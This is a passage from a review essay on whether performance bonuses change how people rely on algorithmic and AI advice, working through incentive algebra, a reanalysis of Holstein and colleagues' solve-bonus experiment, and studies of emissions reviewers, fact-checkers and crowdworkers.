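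Asking for a first estimate may also matter. In the honours task, participants had the formula while they thought about each student, so extra thought could go into finding reasons to depart from it. In the Airbnb task, they did their thinking before they saw the advice. The timing data indirectly support this explanation, since pay lengthened the first stage and left the second almost unchanged. Asking for a first estimate could also have made people use the advice less, because a person who has just worked hard on a number may be reluctant to give it up. Greiner and colleagues asked everyone who received advice for a first estimate, so testing the idea would require a study that asks only a random half of each group, paid and unpaid.

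Researchers have studied feedback more, but they have not isolated its effect on how people respond to pay. Feedback might drive people away from a good rule, as Arkes and colleagues suspected, but it can also show them that the algorithm does better than they do. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* describes a test of this in which people forecast 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall, with clear feedback and financial incentives. Irlenbusch surveys forecasting experiments in which aversion fell as people learned how their record compared with the algorithm's. The survey also covers Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), who found that such feedback increases reliance but rarely removes the wish to stay in control. The Airbnb experiment did not vary feedback, so it also does not show whether pay would raise reliance with feedback and lower it without, or the reverse.

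Attitudes to algorithms have changed a lot since 1986. Logg and colleagues note that people now use algorithms in place of secretaries, travel agents, matchmakers and film critics, which seems at odds with older findings of distrust. In a share-price experiment, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (*Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*, 2024) found that participants valued an algorithm's forecasts more highly than those of financial experts or peers, even though the algorithm did no better and sometimes worse. They suggest that perceptions have shifted, particularly among students. The Airbnb participants were similar in age to these students.

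Greater trust in algorithms would by itself explain why people use them more, with or without a bonus. It explains a change in the effect of pay only if a bonus strengthens whichever preference people already have. In 1986 people may often have preferred their own judgment, and in the 2020s they may more often prefer the algorithm's, so the same bonus would have reduced their use of the algorithm then and would increase it now. This fits the questionnaire results, in which paid participants used the algorithm more without finding it much more credible. But the positive effect of mentioning human experts suggests that participants still had some reservations about pure algorithms. To test this explanation, researchers could repeat the 1986 task now, or measure participants' trust in the algorithm before offering them a bonus.

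### When a wrong answer costs money

Performance pay can also take the form of a penalty, and the evidence on penalties is less favourable to the view that higher stakes increase reliance. *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment on whether the fear of losing money would overcome algorithm aversion. People were less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert when their decision carried a risk of loss. This may be because a loss feels worse when it follows from someone else's choice.

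Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a more direct test of this, planned for autumn 2026, in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. The 400 participants will count objects in pictures under time pressure. They will earn 25 cents for each correct answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on their group. The AI's recommendation will be right two times in three, so accepting it every time would earn an average of 12.5 cents per picture at the lowest penalty, 8.3 cents at the middle one and 4.2 cents at the highest.

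Chupak and colleagues expect people to pay more for access to the recommendations as the penalty rises. Correcting a wrong answer is worth 37.5 cents at the lowest penalty and 62.5 cents at the highest, so advice that improves accuracy becomes more valuable. The loss experiment suggests that people may not see the advice as more valuable. The trial also records separately whether a person looks at a recommendation and whether they copy it into their answer, which should help distinguish people who consult the AI from people who defer to it. The trial's registration, last updated in September 2026, lists no results.

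## The view that pay must reward checking where the person can add something

The people who priced Viennese flats for a bonus made more use of good advice but spent hardly any extra time on it once it appeared. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues argue that because such a bonus pays the same for accepting an answer as for working it out, people can rationally accept advice that is worse than their own judgement. They propose a separate bonus for working the answer out, offered where a person is likely to do better than the algorithm. Their argument starts with a short algebraic extension of a 2021 model by Bansal and colleagues.

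### Why accepting can pay better than working

A person sees a recommendation, knows how likely it is to be right, and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right final answer earns a reward g, and a wrong one costs a penalty b. Solving also costs effort c, whatever the result, where c is the sum of money that would just make up for the time and strain. Write A for the AI's chance of being right and H for the person's chance when solving alone. On average, the two choices are worth:

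accept: A × g − (1 − A) × b

solve: H × g − (1 − H) × b − c

These simplify to A(g + b) − b for accepting and H(g + b) − b − c for solving. The −b cancels, and dividing by g + b shows that accepting is at least as good when

A ≥ H − c / (g + b)

If effort cost nothing, the person would use their own judgment or the algorithm's, whichever was more accurate. When effort is costly, they will follow the algorithm even if it is less accurate than they are, as long as the gap is smaller than c / (g + b), where c is the cost of the effort and g + b is the money at stake.

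Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving a case takes 1p worth of effort. The effort lowers the minimum accuracy at which people accept advice by 1/6, or 16.7 percentage points, so someone who is right 80% of the time alone accepts any advice that is at least 63.3% accurate. At 63.3%, accepting earns 3.8p on average, the same as solving, which earns 4.8p less 1p of effort. If this person gets 100 cases with advice that is 70% accurate, accepting all of it gives 70 right answers instead of 80, which loses 60p in pay but saves £1 of effort.

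Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance, even though 70 of the 100 accepted answers are right. They use the term for accepting advice that is less accurate than one's own judgement would be, not for accepting a wrong recommendation.

Higher stakes shrink the gap but never close it. Doubling the reward to 12p halves the gap to 8.3 points, so the person accepts advice that is at least 71.7% accurate. Keeping the 6p reward and adding a 6p penalty has the same effect. Reducing the gap to one point would require a reward of £1 per case.

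The alternative is a bonus s, which the person gets only for solving a case and getting it right. Solving is then worth H(g + s + b) − b − c, and the person accepts when

A ≥ H + (s × H − c) / (g + b)

The gap disappears when s × H = c, so the right bonus is c / H. For the person in the example, that is 1p / 0.8 = 1.25p. They earn it on 80% of the cases they solve, an average of 1p a case, which exactly offsets their effort. Someone who is right only half the time needs 2p. A bonus that is too large causes the opposite problem. At 3p, the bar for the 80% person rises above 100%, so they would solve every case alone even if the algorithm were never wrong.

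Closing the gap completely may not be the right aim, because checking takes effort. If the person is 80% accurate and the advice is 79% accurate, the bonus leads them to spend effort they value at 1p to gain one percentage point of accuracy. That is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth at least £1. It may well be worth that much to a hospital reading scans, but probably not to a firm sorting holiday photos. The case for the bonus therefore depends on the employer valuing a right answer well above what it pays for one.

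The model also assumes that people know A and H for every case before they do any work. But a radiologist usually can't tell how likely she is to beat the software on a scan until she has looked at it. She can also do something between accepting the software's answer and solving the case herself, such as glancing at the spot the software flagged. Much real checking is like this, and the model leaves it out.

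### An experiment with distorted pictures

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, rated at one of four levels from very low to very high. They could accept the label or solve the image themselves on a screen that showed the 16 categories but not the AI's answer.

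The AI was DenseNet-161, an image-recognition network of a 2017 design, which the researchers retrained on distorted images. It labelled 67.5% of its test images correctly, but that figure mattered little here because the researchers picked the 30 images to suit the experiment. On ten, the AI was right and most earlier human labellers had struggled. On another ten, the AI was wrong and people had mostly done well. On the last ten, people and the AI did about equally well or badly. A participant who accepted every AI label would have got 15 of the 30 right.

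All three payment schemes offered up to £1.80. The baseline group earned 6p for each right answer, however they reached it. The static-bonus group earned 3p for a right answer and 3p more if they had solved the image themselves. The dynamic-bonus group also earned 3p for a right answer, and 6p more if they had solved the image themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
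|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on finished images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose "solve", then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The gain from the dynamic bonus was concentrated on the images that people handled better than the AI, where their checking could add something. The dynamic group got 57.3% of these images right, against 49.9% for the baseline group and 48.2% for the static group. It also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong labels on them (13.1% against 22.1%), which alone would explain most of its higher accuracy.

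The dynamic bonus made people slower. They finished about two fewer images than the baseline group and reported a heavier mental load, by 0.40 on a questionnaire where the baseline averaged 4.18. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person in five minutes in the dynamic group, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 in the static group. The slower pace matters for a content moderator with a queue to clear, but a doctor who sees every patient eventually may care only about accuracy.

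The static bonus was meant to make solving every image as profitable as accepting every label. The researchers assumed that solving would take 20 seconds, so a person who solved everything would reach only 15 images in five minutes and get 7.5 right, half as many as someone who accepted everything. Paying double for solved answers would make up the difference. But the static group chose "solve" on most images and still got through 27, about 11 seconds each. Solving took much less time than the researchers had assumed, so the bonus was too generous.

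### Collecting the bonus without doing the work

Solving was so quick partly because participants could choose "solve", remember the label they had just seen, and enter it. One participant wrote that even when the AI was correct, they would "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus". The 45.4% in the static group is an upper limit on copying, because it also includes people who recognised the object themselves and agreed with the AI. Even in the baseline group, where copying earned nothing, the figure was 17.3%.

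Adding acceptances to these matching answers better shows how much people's reliance changed. If both rates are shares of all images, final answers agreed with the AI on about 68% of images in the baseline group, 58% in the static group and 52% in the dynamic group. Agreement therefore fell much less than acceptances, which dropped from 50.5% to 13.0% in the static group and 19.9% in the dynamic group.

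The ten images on which the AI was right and people struggled support the same conclusion. The baseline group accepted the AI's label on 73.4% of these images and got 81.4% right, so they must have been right on only about 30% of those they labelled themselves. The same calculation gives 77% for the static group and 73% for the dynamic group. Many people in these two groups got the answer from the AI, either by copying its label or by recognising the object once the AI had named it, and had not become that much better at recognising blurred objects.

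Copying undermines the algebra as well. Suppose entering the AI's answer costs 0.2p of effort instead of the 1p for real work. With the 1.25p bonus that should close the gap, the person now compares copying with solving, and copying wins when

A ≥ H − (1 − 0.2) / (6 + 1.25)

That leaves a gap of 11 points, down from 16.7. Most of the original distortion remains, and the employer is also paying a bonus. Asking people to answer before they see the advice, as the Airbnb experiment did, would stop the copying, but everyone would then have to work through every case, including the ones the algorithm handles better.

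### Which results hold up

The reported statistics are much stronger than 180 people could provide. The dynamic group's accuracy was one percentage point above the baseline group's, an effect size of 0.087, meaning that the gap was 0.087 of a standard deviation. Statisticians judge such gaps with a t-value, the difference divided by its standard error, and a value below about 2 could easily be chance. With equal groups of n people, t is roughly the effect size times √(n/2):

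0.087 × √(60/2) ≈ 0.5

*When Thinking Pays Off* reports a t-value of 5.04, probably because of how the researchers weighted participants. People finished different numbers of images, so the researchers gave more weight to those whose scores were more precise. Each participant's weight was the number of images they finished divided by p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy or acceptance rate. Someone who finished 25 images and got 65% right has a weight of 110, and 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,600. Using 6,600 instead of 60 in the formula gives a t-value of 5.0.

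The weighted t-test in statsmodels, a Python package, can produce this error. It assumes that the weights add up to the sample size, so it counts a weight of 110 as 110 separate people. Holstein and colleagues do not name their software, so the cause is a guess, but their effect sizes can only produce their t-values with a sample of thousands.

Redoing the sum with 60 people a group, and taking the reported effect sizes as given, separates the solid results from the weak ones:

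| Compared with the baseline group | Effect size | Reported t | t with 60 a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, static bonus | −1.59 | −133 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, dynamic bonus | −1.34 | −97 | −7.3 |
| Solved answers matching the AI, static bonus | 1.68 | 43 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy, static bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, dynamic bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI, dynamic bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

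Participants clicked "accept" less when solving paid a bonus, and the static bonus led more of them to solve and then give the AI's answer. But none of the differences in accuracy is distinguishable from chance, including the one that matters most for the theory, the 7-point gain where people beat the AI. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six. An experiment would need around 250 people per group to detect it reliably, and around 2,000 per group to detect the overall gain of one point.

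The weighting also distorts the averages. A participant who accepts half of 25 recommendations gets a weight of 100, while one who accepts a single recommendation gets about 650. The researchers capped the most extreme weights, but the averages still lean towards people who accepted nearly all or nearly none of the recommendations. The three kinds of image were equally numerous, so averaging their separate acceptance rates gives a rough check. That average is 48% for the baseline group, 21% for the static group and 33% for the dynamic group, so the real fall in acceptance was probably smaller than the headline figures. The same check on accuracy puts the dynamic group about four points ahead of the baseline group instead of one, and the static group level with the baseline group. The dynamic bonus may well have helped, but sixty people per group are too few to be sure. Reanalysing the data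 with equal weights would be an easy first step.

The results on speed come from ordinary unweighted tests and are more trustworthy. They show a clear difference between the static and dynamic groups, but a weaker one between the dynamic group and the baseline (p = 0.09). The researchers also estimate that mental load accounts for 26% of the dynamic group's slowdown, but the uncertainty ranges from −154% to 225%, so the estimate is uninformative.

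### Stakes and the option to say "I don't know"

The model also predicts that raising the stakes, g + b, should make people less willing to accept bad advice. The July 2026 experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, on small visual details in films, come close to testing this. Three of the five experiments, with 2,508 participants in total, compared having no stakes with gaining 10 cents for a right answer and losing 10 cents for a wrong one. Participants could also say "I don't know", which earned and lost nothing. Under these stakes, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure.

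The three experiments differed in small ways. In Study 2, participants read an explanation of the stakes once and reported how confident they were in each answer. In Study 3, they saw the stakes before every question and did not report their confidence. In Study 4, the AI's advice appeared automatically, without people having to ask for it.

| | "I don't know": no stakes | "I don't know": stakes | Right: no stakes | Right: stakes |
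|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17.3% | 21.1% | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1.4% | 1.8% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Study 3, no AI | 31.7% | 40.7% | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 1.7% | 7.8% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Study 4, no AI | 34.5% | 39.3% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1.2% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

Stakes raised accuracy among people with AI advice in all three experiments, but among people without it only in Study 2. After the results of Study 4, the paper states that incentives improve accuracy "specifically when AI advice is unavailable". This contradicts the figures and the rest of the paper, and "unavailable" should be "available". Even with that correction, the claim fits only Studies 3 and 4, where stakes helped people with AI advice significantly more than people without it. In Study 2 the two gains were similar.

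The advice was nearly always wrong, so the share of answers that were either right or "I don't know" roughly measures how often people successfully overrode it. In Study 4 that share rose from 8% without stakes to 21% with them. In Study 3 requests for advice fell from an average of 5.27 of the six questions to 4.53. Both changes are in the direction the effort model predicts.

In Study 4, about four in five answers were still wrong when people had both advice and stakes. Lack of effort is a poor explanation, because saying "I don't know" takes no effort and would have protected participants from any loss. Under the stated rule, the group with AI advice lost an average of 6.4 cents a question, or 39 cents over the six questions. The group without advice lost less than one cent a question, mostly because its members said "I don't know" far more often.

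People's beliefs about the advice fit better. In Study 2, average confidence without stakes was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, although the second group was right about a third as often. Someone who thinks the advice is 75% reliable and their own guess 30% reliable should accept the advice at any stakes, however little effort a second look would take. The model can only correct people whose beliefs about A and H are reasonably accurate. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were often right when Marcoccia and colleagues gave them the same questions, though all three failed to name the car that one character drives. Nobody yet knows whether people are as quick to stop answering "I don't know" when the advice is usually good.

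Pay can also increase effort on tasks where extra effort barely improves accuracy. In one experiment, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. When the experimenters presented the bonus as money workers could lose, the workers took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the advice came without an explanation and was wrong, they also kept correct first answers less often. A 30-second limit did more harm, because workers rushed, finished in about 20 seconds and relied on the AI. In the model's terms, c rose while H stayed close to one half, and a bonus for solving would only have raised c further.

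### When the algorithm is nearly always right

As algorithms improve, it takes more money to motivate checking by paying for accuracy. Even someone who catches every error gains an average of only (1 − A)(g + b) per case over someone who accepts everything. Checking is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds c, so the money at stake, g + b, must exceed c / (1 − A). If a check takes effort equivalent to 1p, the money at stake must exceed 10p a case when the algorithm is 90% accurate, £1 at 99% and £10 at 99.9%.

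According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Bastani and Cachon (2025) and Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) had already found that when pay is based on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain human effort grows without limit as the AI improves. The paper extends this result to every payment rule that depends only on observed accuracy, so a different formula based on accuracy alone would fail too. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an account of related research in the business magazine Knowledge at Wharton, firms may respond by delaying adoption of a better system, running it without a reviewer and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable one because it keeps reviewers alert.

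The employer has to pay for something other than the final answer. Holstein and colleagues try this with a bonus for solving, but it depends on knowing which cases the person can improve. They use the AI's confidence as a guide, but the cases where the AI is unsure and likely to be wrong may be just as hard for a person. On the images that carried the 6p bonus, accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 52.4% for the baseline group on the same images. The AI's confidence must also match how often it is right, so the researchers adjusted their AI's scores. They warn that such adjustments work better for some systems than others.

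Employers can also pay for checking by planting errors. If an employer hides known errors in 5% of cases and pays 20p for each one a reviewer catches, a careful reviewer earns an average of 1p a case for checking, even if the algorithm almost never fails. This depends on the planted errors looking like real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot the planted errors will earn the money while missing the real ones.

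### People who reject better advice

The effort model can explain why people accept advice that is worse than their own judgement, but not why they reject advice that is better, because effort only makes accepting more attractive. If A is higher than H, accepting gives a better chance of the reward and takes no effort. Yet people often override better advice, as Mishra and colleagues' car buyers did on a fifth of their trials. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that people are not purely rational, and mention biases and attitudes to risk as possible additions.

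Two additions to the algebra show why performance pay could draw some people away from a good rule and others towards it. The first is overconfidence. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time. With a 6p reward and 1p of effort, they accept advice that is at least 63.3% accurate, so they accept a formula that is right 70% of the time, like the one in the 1986 honours experiment. The effort they save is worth more to them than the accuracy they think they lose. If the reward doubles, they accept only advice that is at least 71.7% accurate, so they ignore the formula and are right 60% of the time instead of 70%.

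The other addition is that people may prefer their own answer. Suppose a second person knows that they are right 60% of the time, but gets 2p worth of satisfaction from giving their own answer, which outweighs the 1p of effort it takes. With a 6p reward, they reject any advice that is less than 76.7% accurate, including the 70% formula. When the reward doubles, the threshold falls to 68.3% and they accept the formula. This person behaves like the paid participants in the Airbnb experiment, who had already made their own estimate before they saw the advice, so accepting it saved them little effort and mainly meant giving up their own number.

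An experimenter could tell these people apart by asking them, before offering any money, how many cases out of ten they expect to get right alone. The difference matters for Holstein and colleagues' proposal, because a bonus for solving makes rejecting good advice more attractive to both. In their experiment, on the images where the AI was right and people struggled, acceptance was 73.4% in the baseline group, 52.3% with the dynamic bonus and 29.7% with the static one.

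## The view that a bonus changes little

Most bonuses reward only accuracy, and several experiments suggest that such bonuses often change little. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, a prize for the most accurate reviewers made almost no difference to how 2,784 online workers treated the AI's figures. The bonuses in *When Thinking Pays Off* did cut reliance on the AI sharply, because they paid people for working out answers themselves.

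The reviewers were US residents on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and each earned £1.95 for reviewing ten tables. Beck and colleagues wrote the supposed AI figures by hand to control where the errors fell. They copied four kinds of mistake that a language model had made on similar reports: a value from the wrong year, a value for the wrong type of emission, a mistyped number, and a value that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. Those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

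The experiment varied three things, which made eight groups. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half the reviewers had to type in the correct value whenever they clicked "Incorrect". Before they began, half of all reviewers saw a screen that offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

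### A prize worth about 7.5p

The bonus had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, the number of overrides, over-reliance or under-reliance. Reviewers who could win it overrode very slightly more figures, including correct ones. Each comparison had roughly 1,400 people in each group, and a two-point difference in accuracy from another part of the design was statistically significant. If the bonus had raised accuracy by three points or more, the effect would very probably have been detected.

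Beck and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The task may have been too hard for extra effort to help, reviewers may already have been doing their best, and the prize may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

The prize was small. A reviewer with an average chance of winning could expect 0.10 × £0.75 = £0.075, which is less than 4% of the basic payment. Reviewers spent about 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others, or roughly nine minutes in all. At their basic rate of pay, they earned 7.5p in about 20 seconds. Even a reviewer who doubled their chance of winning by checking all ten tables more carefully would have earned only another 7.5p on average.

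The evidence that reviewers were already trying hard is less direct. Some wrote to the researchers that they enjoyed the work, and many took longer than expected. Accuracy also differed a lot from table to table, which would be unlikely if most people were clicking at random.

### Errors that effort could not catch

Reviewers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission, but only 31% of values that broke the emissions rules. Only 21% correctly handled another table, where the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

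Money can't supply this knowledge within nine minutes, but it could still have helped with the other errors. A reviewer can catch a mistyped number by comparing it with the table, and nearly one in five reviewers missed it. If the two hard tables were both among the seven that counted, then reviewers who handled the other five perfectly would have raised average accuracy from about 67% to

(5 + 0.31 + 0.21) / 7 ≈ 79%

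Lack of knowledge therefore explains why accuracy could not approach 100%, but not why it stayed at 67%.

The hard tables also affected who could win the prize. A reviewer who got the five easier tables right and both hard ones wrong would have scored five out of seven. If success on one table was unrelated to success on another, about a fifth of reviewers would have scored six or seven, so a score of five would not have reached the top 10%. Winning would then have taken knowledge or lucky guesses on the hard tables, as well as care.

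### Sceptics and the duty to correct

Reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task, using a six-question survey that they presented as unrelated to it. The more sceptical half of those who answered caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, even after controlling for demographics and time spent.

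The mix of right and wrong figures favoured sceptics. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a reviewer who always clicked "Incorrect" would have scored 57%, and one who always clicked "Correct" would have scored 43%. Sceptics also overrode more of the right figures, so part of their advantage may have come from a general tendency to reject the AI's figures. For example, if a sceptic overrode 75% of wrong figures and 30% of right ones, while an AI enthusiast overrode 65% and 20%, the sceptic would average 5.1 correct answers on the seven tables and the enthusiast 5.0. If the AI were right on nine tables out of ten, the sceptic would average 7.1 correct answers out of ten and the enthusiast 7.9.

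Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so they could also stand in for something else, such as a careful temperament. Only 1,230 of the reviewers answered the questions about attitudes, and the other 1,554 performed much like those keener on AI. A firm that recruits online without asking about attitudes may therefore get reviewers who tend to accept its AI's mistakes.

Reviewers who saw three wrong figures at the start treated the remaining seven much as other reviewers did, and showed no sign of the aversion to algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues had reported. Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers either already had firm views about AI or judged each figure on its own. Reviewers who missed the early errors also had no reason to change their minds.

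Reviewers who had to type in the correct value did override the AI less often, presumably because clicking "Correct" saved them a step. This seems to fit the effort model. Typing took little effort, but reviewers had to do it with every override, whereas the prize was remote.

Beck and colleagues describe the consequences differently in different parts of their paper. In its abstract, and in the abstract of the version published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, they emphasise that the duty made people accept more wrong figures. But on simple averages, accuracy was higher with the duty than without it, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). In regressions that allow for reviewers' characteristics, the duty made no difference to accuracy.

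The results are easier to reconcile when under-reliance is included. The duty made people override fewer wrong figures, which lowered accuracy, but also fewer right ones, which raised it. A two-point gain over seven tables is 0.14 more correct decisions per person. If the duty raised over-reliance by two points, for example, people made an average of 0.08 fewer correct decisions on the four wrong figures. Under-reliance on the three right figures must then have fallen by about seven points to produce the overall gain. One plausible reason is that a reviewer who has to supply a better value looks for one and sometimes finds that the AI's figure was right.

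Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the figures and another group correct the ones the first group rejects. This would remove the reason to avoid clicking "Incorrect", but it might bring back some of the mistaken overrides.

### Where bonuses improve online work

Earlier research on crowdsourcing sites helps explain why the prize had so little effect. Those studies disagreed about whether bonuses improved people's work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) explained much of the disagreement by testing bonuses on four tasks, none of which involved an algorithm's advice. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned 50 cents for a task, and some could earn another dollar for good work.

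| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Deciding whether pairs of pictures differ | Yes, 0.17 more pairs right per minute | More pairs right than under any other payment |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No clear effect |

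Camerer and Hogarth's review of laboratory experiments had also suggested that pay improves performance on tasks where extra effort does. In the handwriting task, people already got 95% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. In the speech task, they got only 75% right, but most seem to have written down everything they could make out, and listening harder didn't help. Ho and colleagues recommend that employers first run a small trial on fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better work.

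The time people spent on the emissions task was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (correlation below 0.04). By this test the task resembles transcribing speech, so a bonus should do little. In the regressions, however, slower reviewers were more accurate and caught more errors, though they also overrode more correct figures. Neither result settles whether extra effort helps, because time is only a rough measure of effort.

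The size of the bonus and the target workers had to meet also mattered in the spelling task. Bonuses of 50 cents or a dollar improved the work, but a bonus of 5 cents, a tenth of the basic payment, did not. This may explain why an earlier experiment that paid a bonus of 3 cents on top of 30 found no effect. Workers did better when they had to find 25% or 75% of the errors that other workers found, but a target of 100% produced no significant gain, perhaps because some people gave up.

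Ho and colleagues put these findings into a simple model. A worker chooses a quality of work, q, to maximise

p × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the basic payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are what the worker believes about the chance of getting each payment for work of that quality. A bonus encourages better work only if the worker thinks that better work makes winning noticeably more likely. In the emissions task, b was 75p, but a careful reviewer who didn't know the rules had little chance of winning it.

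On Mechanical Turk, an employer can reject poor work and withhold payment, so even flat pay depends partly on quality. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single spelling error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors on average. Giving everyone an unconditional extra dollar improved the work about as much as the performance bonus did. Ho and colleagues suggest that people worked harder because they had more to lose from a rejection. If the emissions reviewers also worried about rejection, those on flat pay already had a reason to be careful, so a bonus would add less.

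Workers' trust in the employer matters too. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 73% said a bonus would make them try harder, compared with 49% for higher basic pay. But some doubted that employers would pay the bonus, and said it motivated them only if the employer had a good reputation.

### Larger bonuses with AI advice

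A much larger bonus also had little effect in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study in which people fact-checked AI-written sentences. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got 80% right earned a bonus equal to a full hour's pay. They were assisted by a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, since replaced by Google, that was trained to search the web and judge each claim.

The bonus made raters slower. Unassisted raters were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and evidence but not its verdict were 72.4% accurate with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were more accurate with the bonus (67.1% against 61.4%), but this difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many the researchers tested.

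This is better evidence that accuracy bonuses can be weak than the emissions experiment, because an hour's pay is not trivial. But the target of 80% was well above the average score, so many raters may have thought they couldn't reach it. The researchers also told all raters why the work mattered and urged them to put quality before speed, which may have made even the raters without a bonus try hard. And they ran the assisted groups with a bonus a week after the groups without one, so the two sets of raters may have differed in other ways.

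A bonus did reduce over-reliance in one experiment (Vasconcelos et al., 2022, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). In it, 114 people solved difficult mazes with an AI's answer on the screen, earning 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct maze was worth 50 cents.

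The mazes suit a bonus well because anyone willing to trace the path can check the AI's answer, and each maze earns its own reward. But everyone experienced both rates, so the 50 cents may have felt larger beside the 1 cent than it would have alone. Vasconcelos et al. chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point. An employer who pays one steady rate might see a smaller effect.

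### How much payment schemes differ

Studies of people working with AI pay participants in such different ways that a null result in one is weak evidence about another. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies dating up to November 2023, and 47 of them combined a basic payment with a bonus. One offered $1 for taking part and up to another $1 for accurate forecasts, while another gave large bonuses only to the two people who earned the most in a virtual currency. A trip-planning study paid £8 an hour plus 20p for each right answer, and participants earned £8.44 an hour on average, so the bonus added only about 5%.

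Researchers mostly chose bonus amounts by rule of thumb. Many wanted the bonus to make the experiment feel more like a real decision, but few tested whether it did. Among those who varied the amount, one group found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount did not change how much people trusted a model. The two studies used tasks too different for a comparison to show why their results differed.

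Kaur and colleagues also consider paying people more for correct answers on cases the AI gets wrong. This would reward checking the AI's answers more directly than a bonus for overall accuracy. They advise against it when researchers want to study how people naturally use AI, because the payment would encourage the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

The emissions experiment tested one small tournament prize, so it can't show that performance pay in general has little effect. In the Airbnb experiment, tournament pay affected people's use of advice less than individual performance pay did. Beck and colleagues conclude only that employers should not assume a bonus will improve the work.

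A follow-up could test their explanations separately by paying reviewers for each correct table, at several rates, and teaching a random half of them the emissions rules. If the prize was too small, higher rates should help reviewers catch more of the mistyped numbers and wrong years. If reviewers knew too little, the lesson should help them catch the values that broke the rules, but higher rates should not.

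## The view that reputation and job targets outweigh pay for accuracy

Someone who reviews ten emissions tables online has little at stake beyond the fee and a small prize. An employee also wants to keep the job, win promotion and meet the employer's targets. Some economists think these concerns can discourage employees from accepting good advice, however much they are paid for accuracy. A worker who always agrees with the algorithm may look dispensable. Workers may also have targets that following the recommendation doesn't help them meet.

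### Why an unskilled worker might override good advice

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, uses a mathematical model to show that a fully rational worker can have reason to override an algorithm more accurate than they are. The worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. Each worker has a private hunch. Half of workers are high-skill, with hunches that are right more often than the algorithm, and half are low-skill, with hunches that are right less often.

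The worker knows their own skill, but the manager does not. The manager sees the algorithm's recommendation, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome, and uses all three to estimate the probability that the worker is high-skill. The worker wants this estimate to be as high as possible, because future pay depends on it.

Suppose low-skill workers' hunches are right 60% of the time, the algorithm's forecasts 75% and high-skill workers' hunches 90%. Without an algorithm, workers do best to report their hunches honestly. A right forecast raises the manager's belief that the worker is high-skill from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

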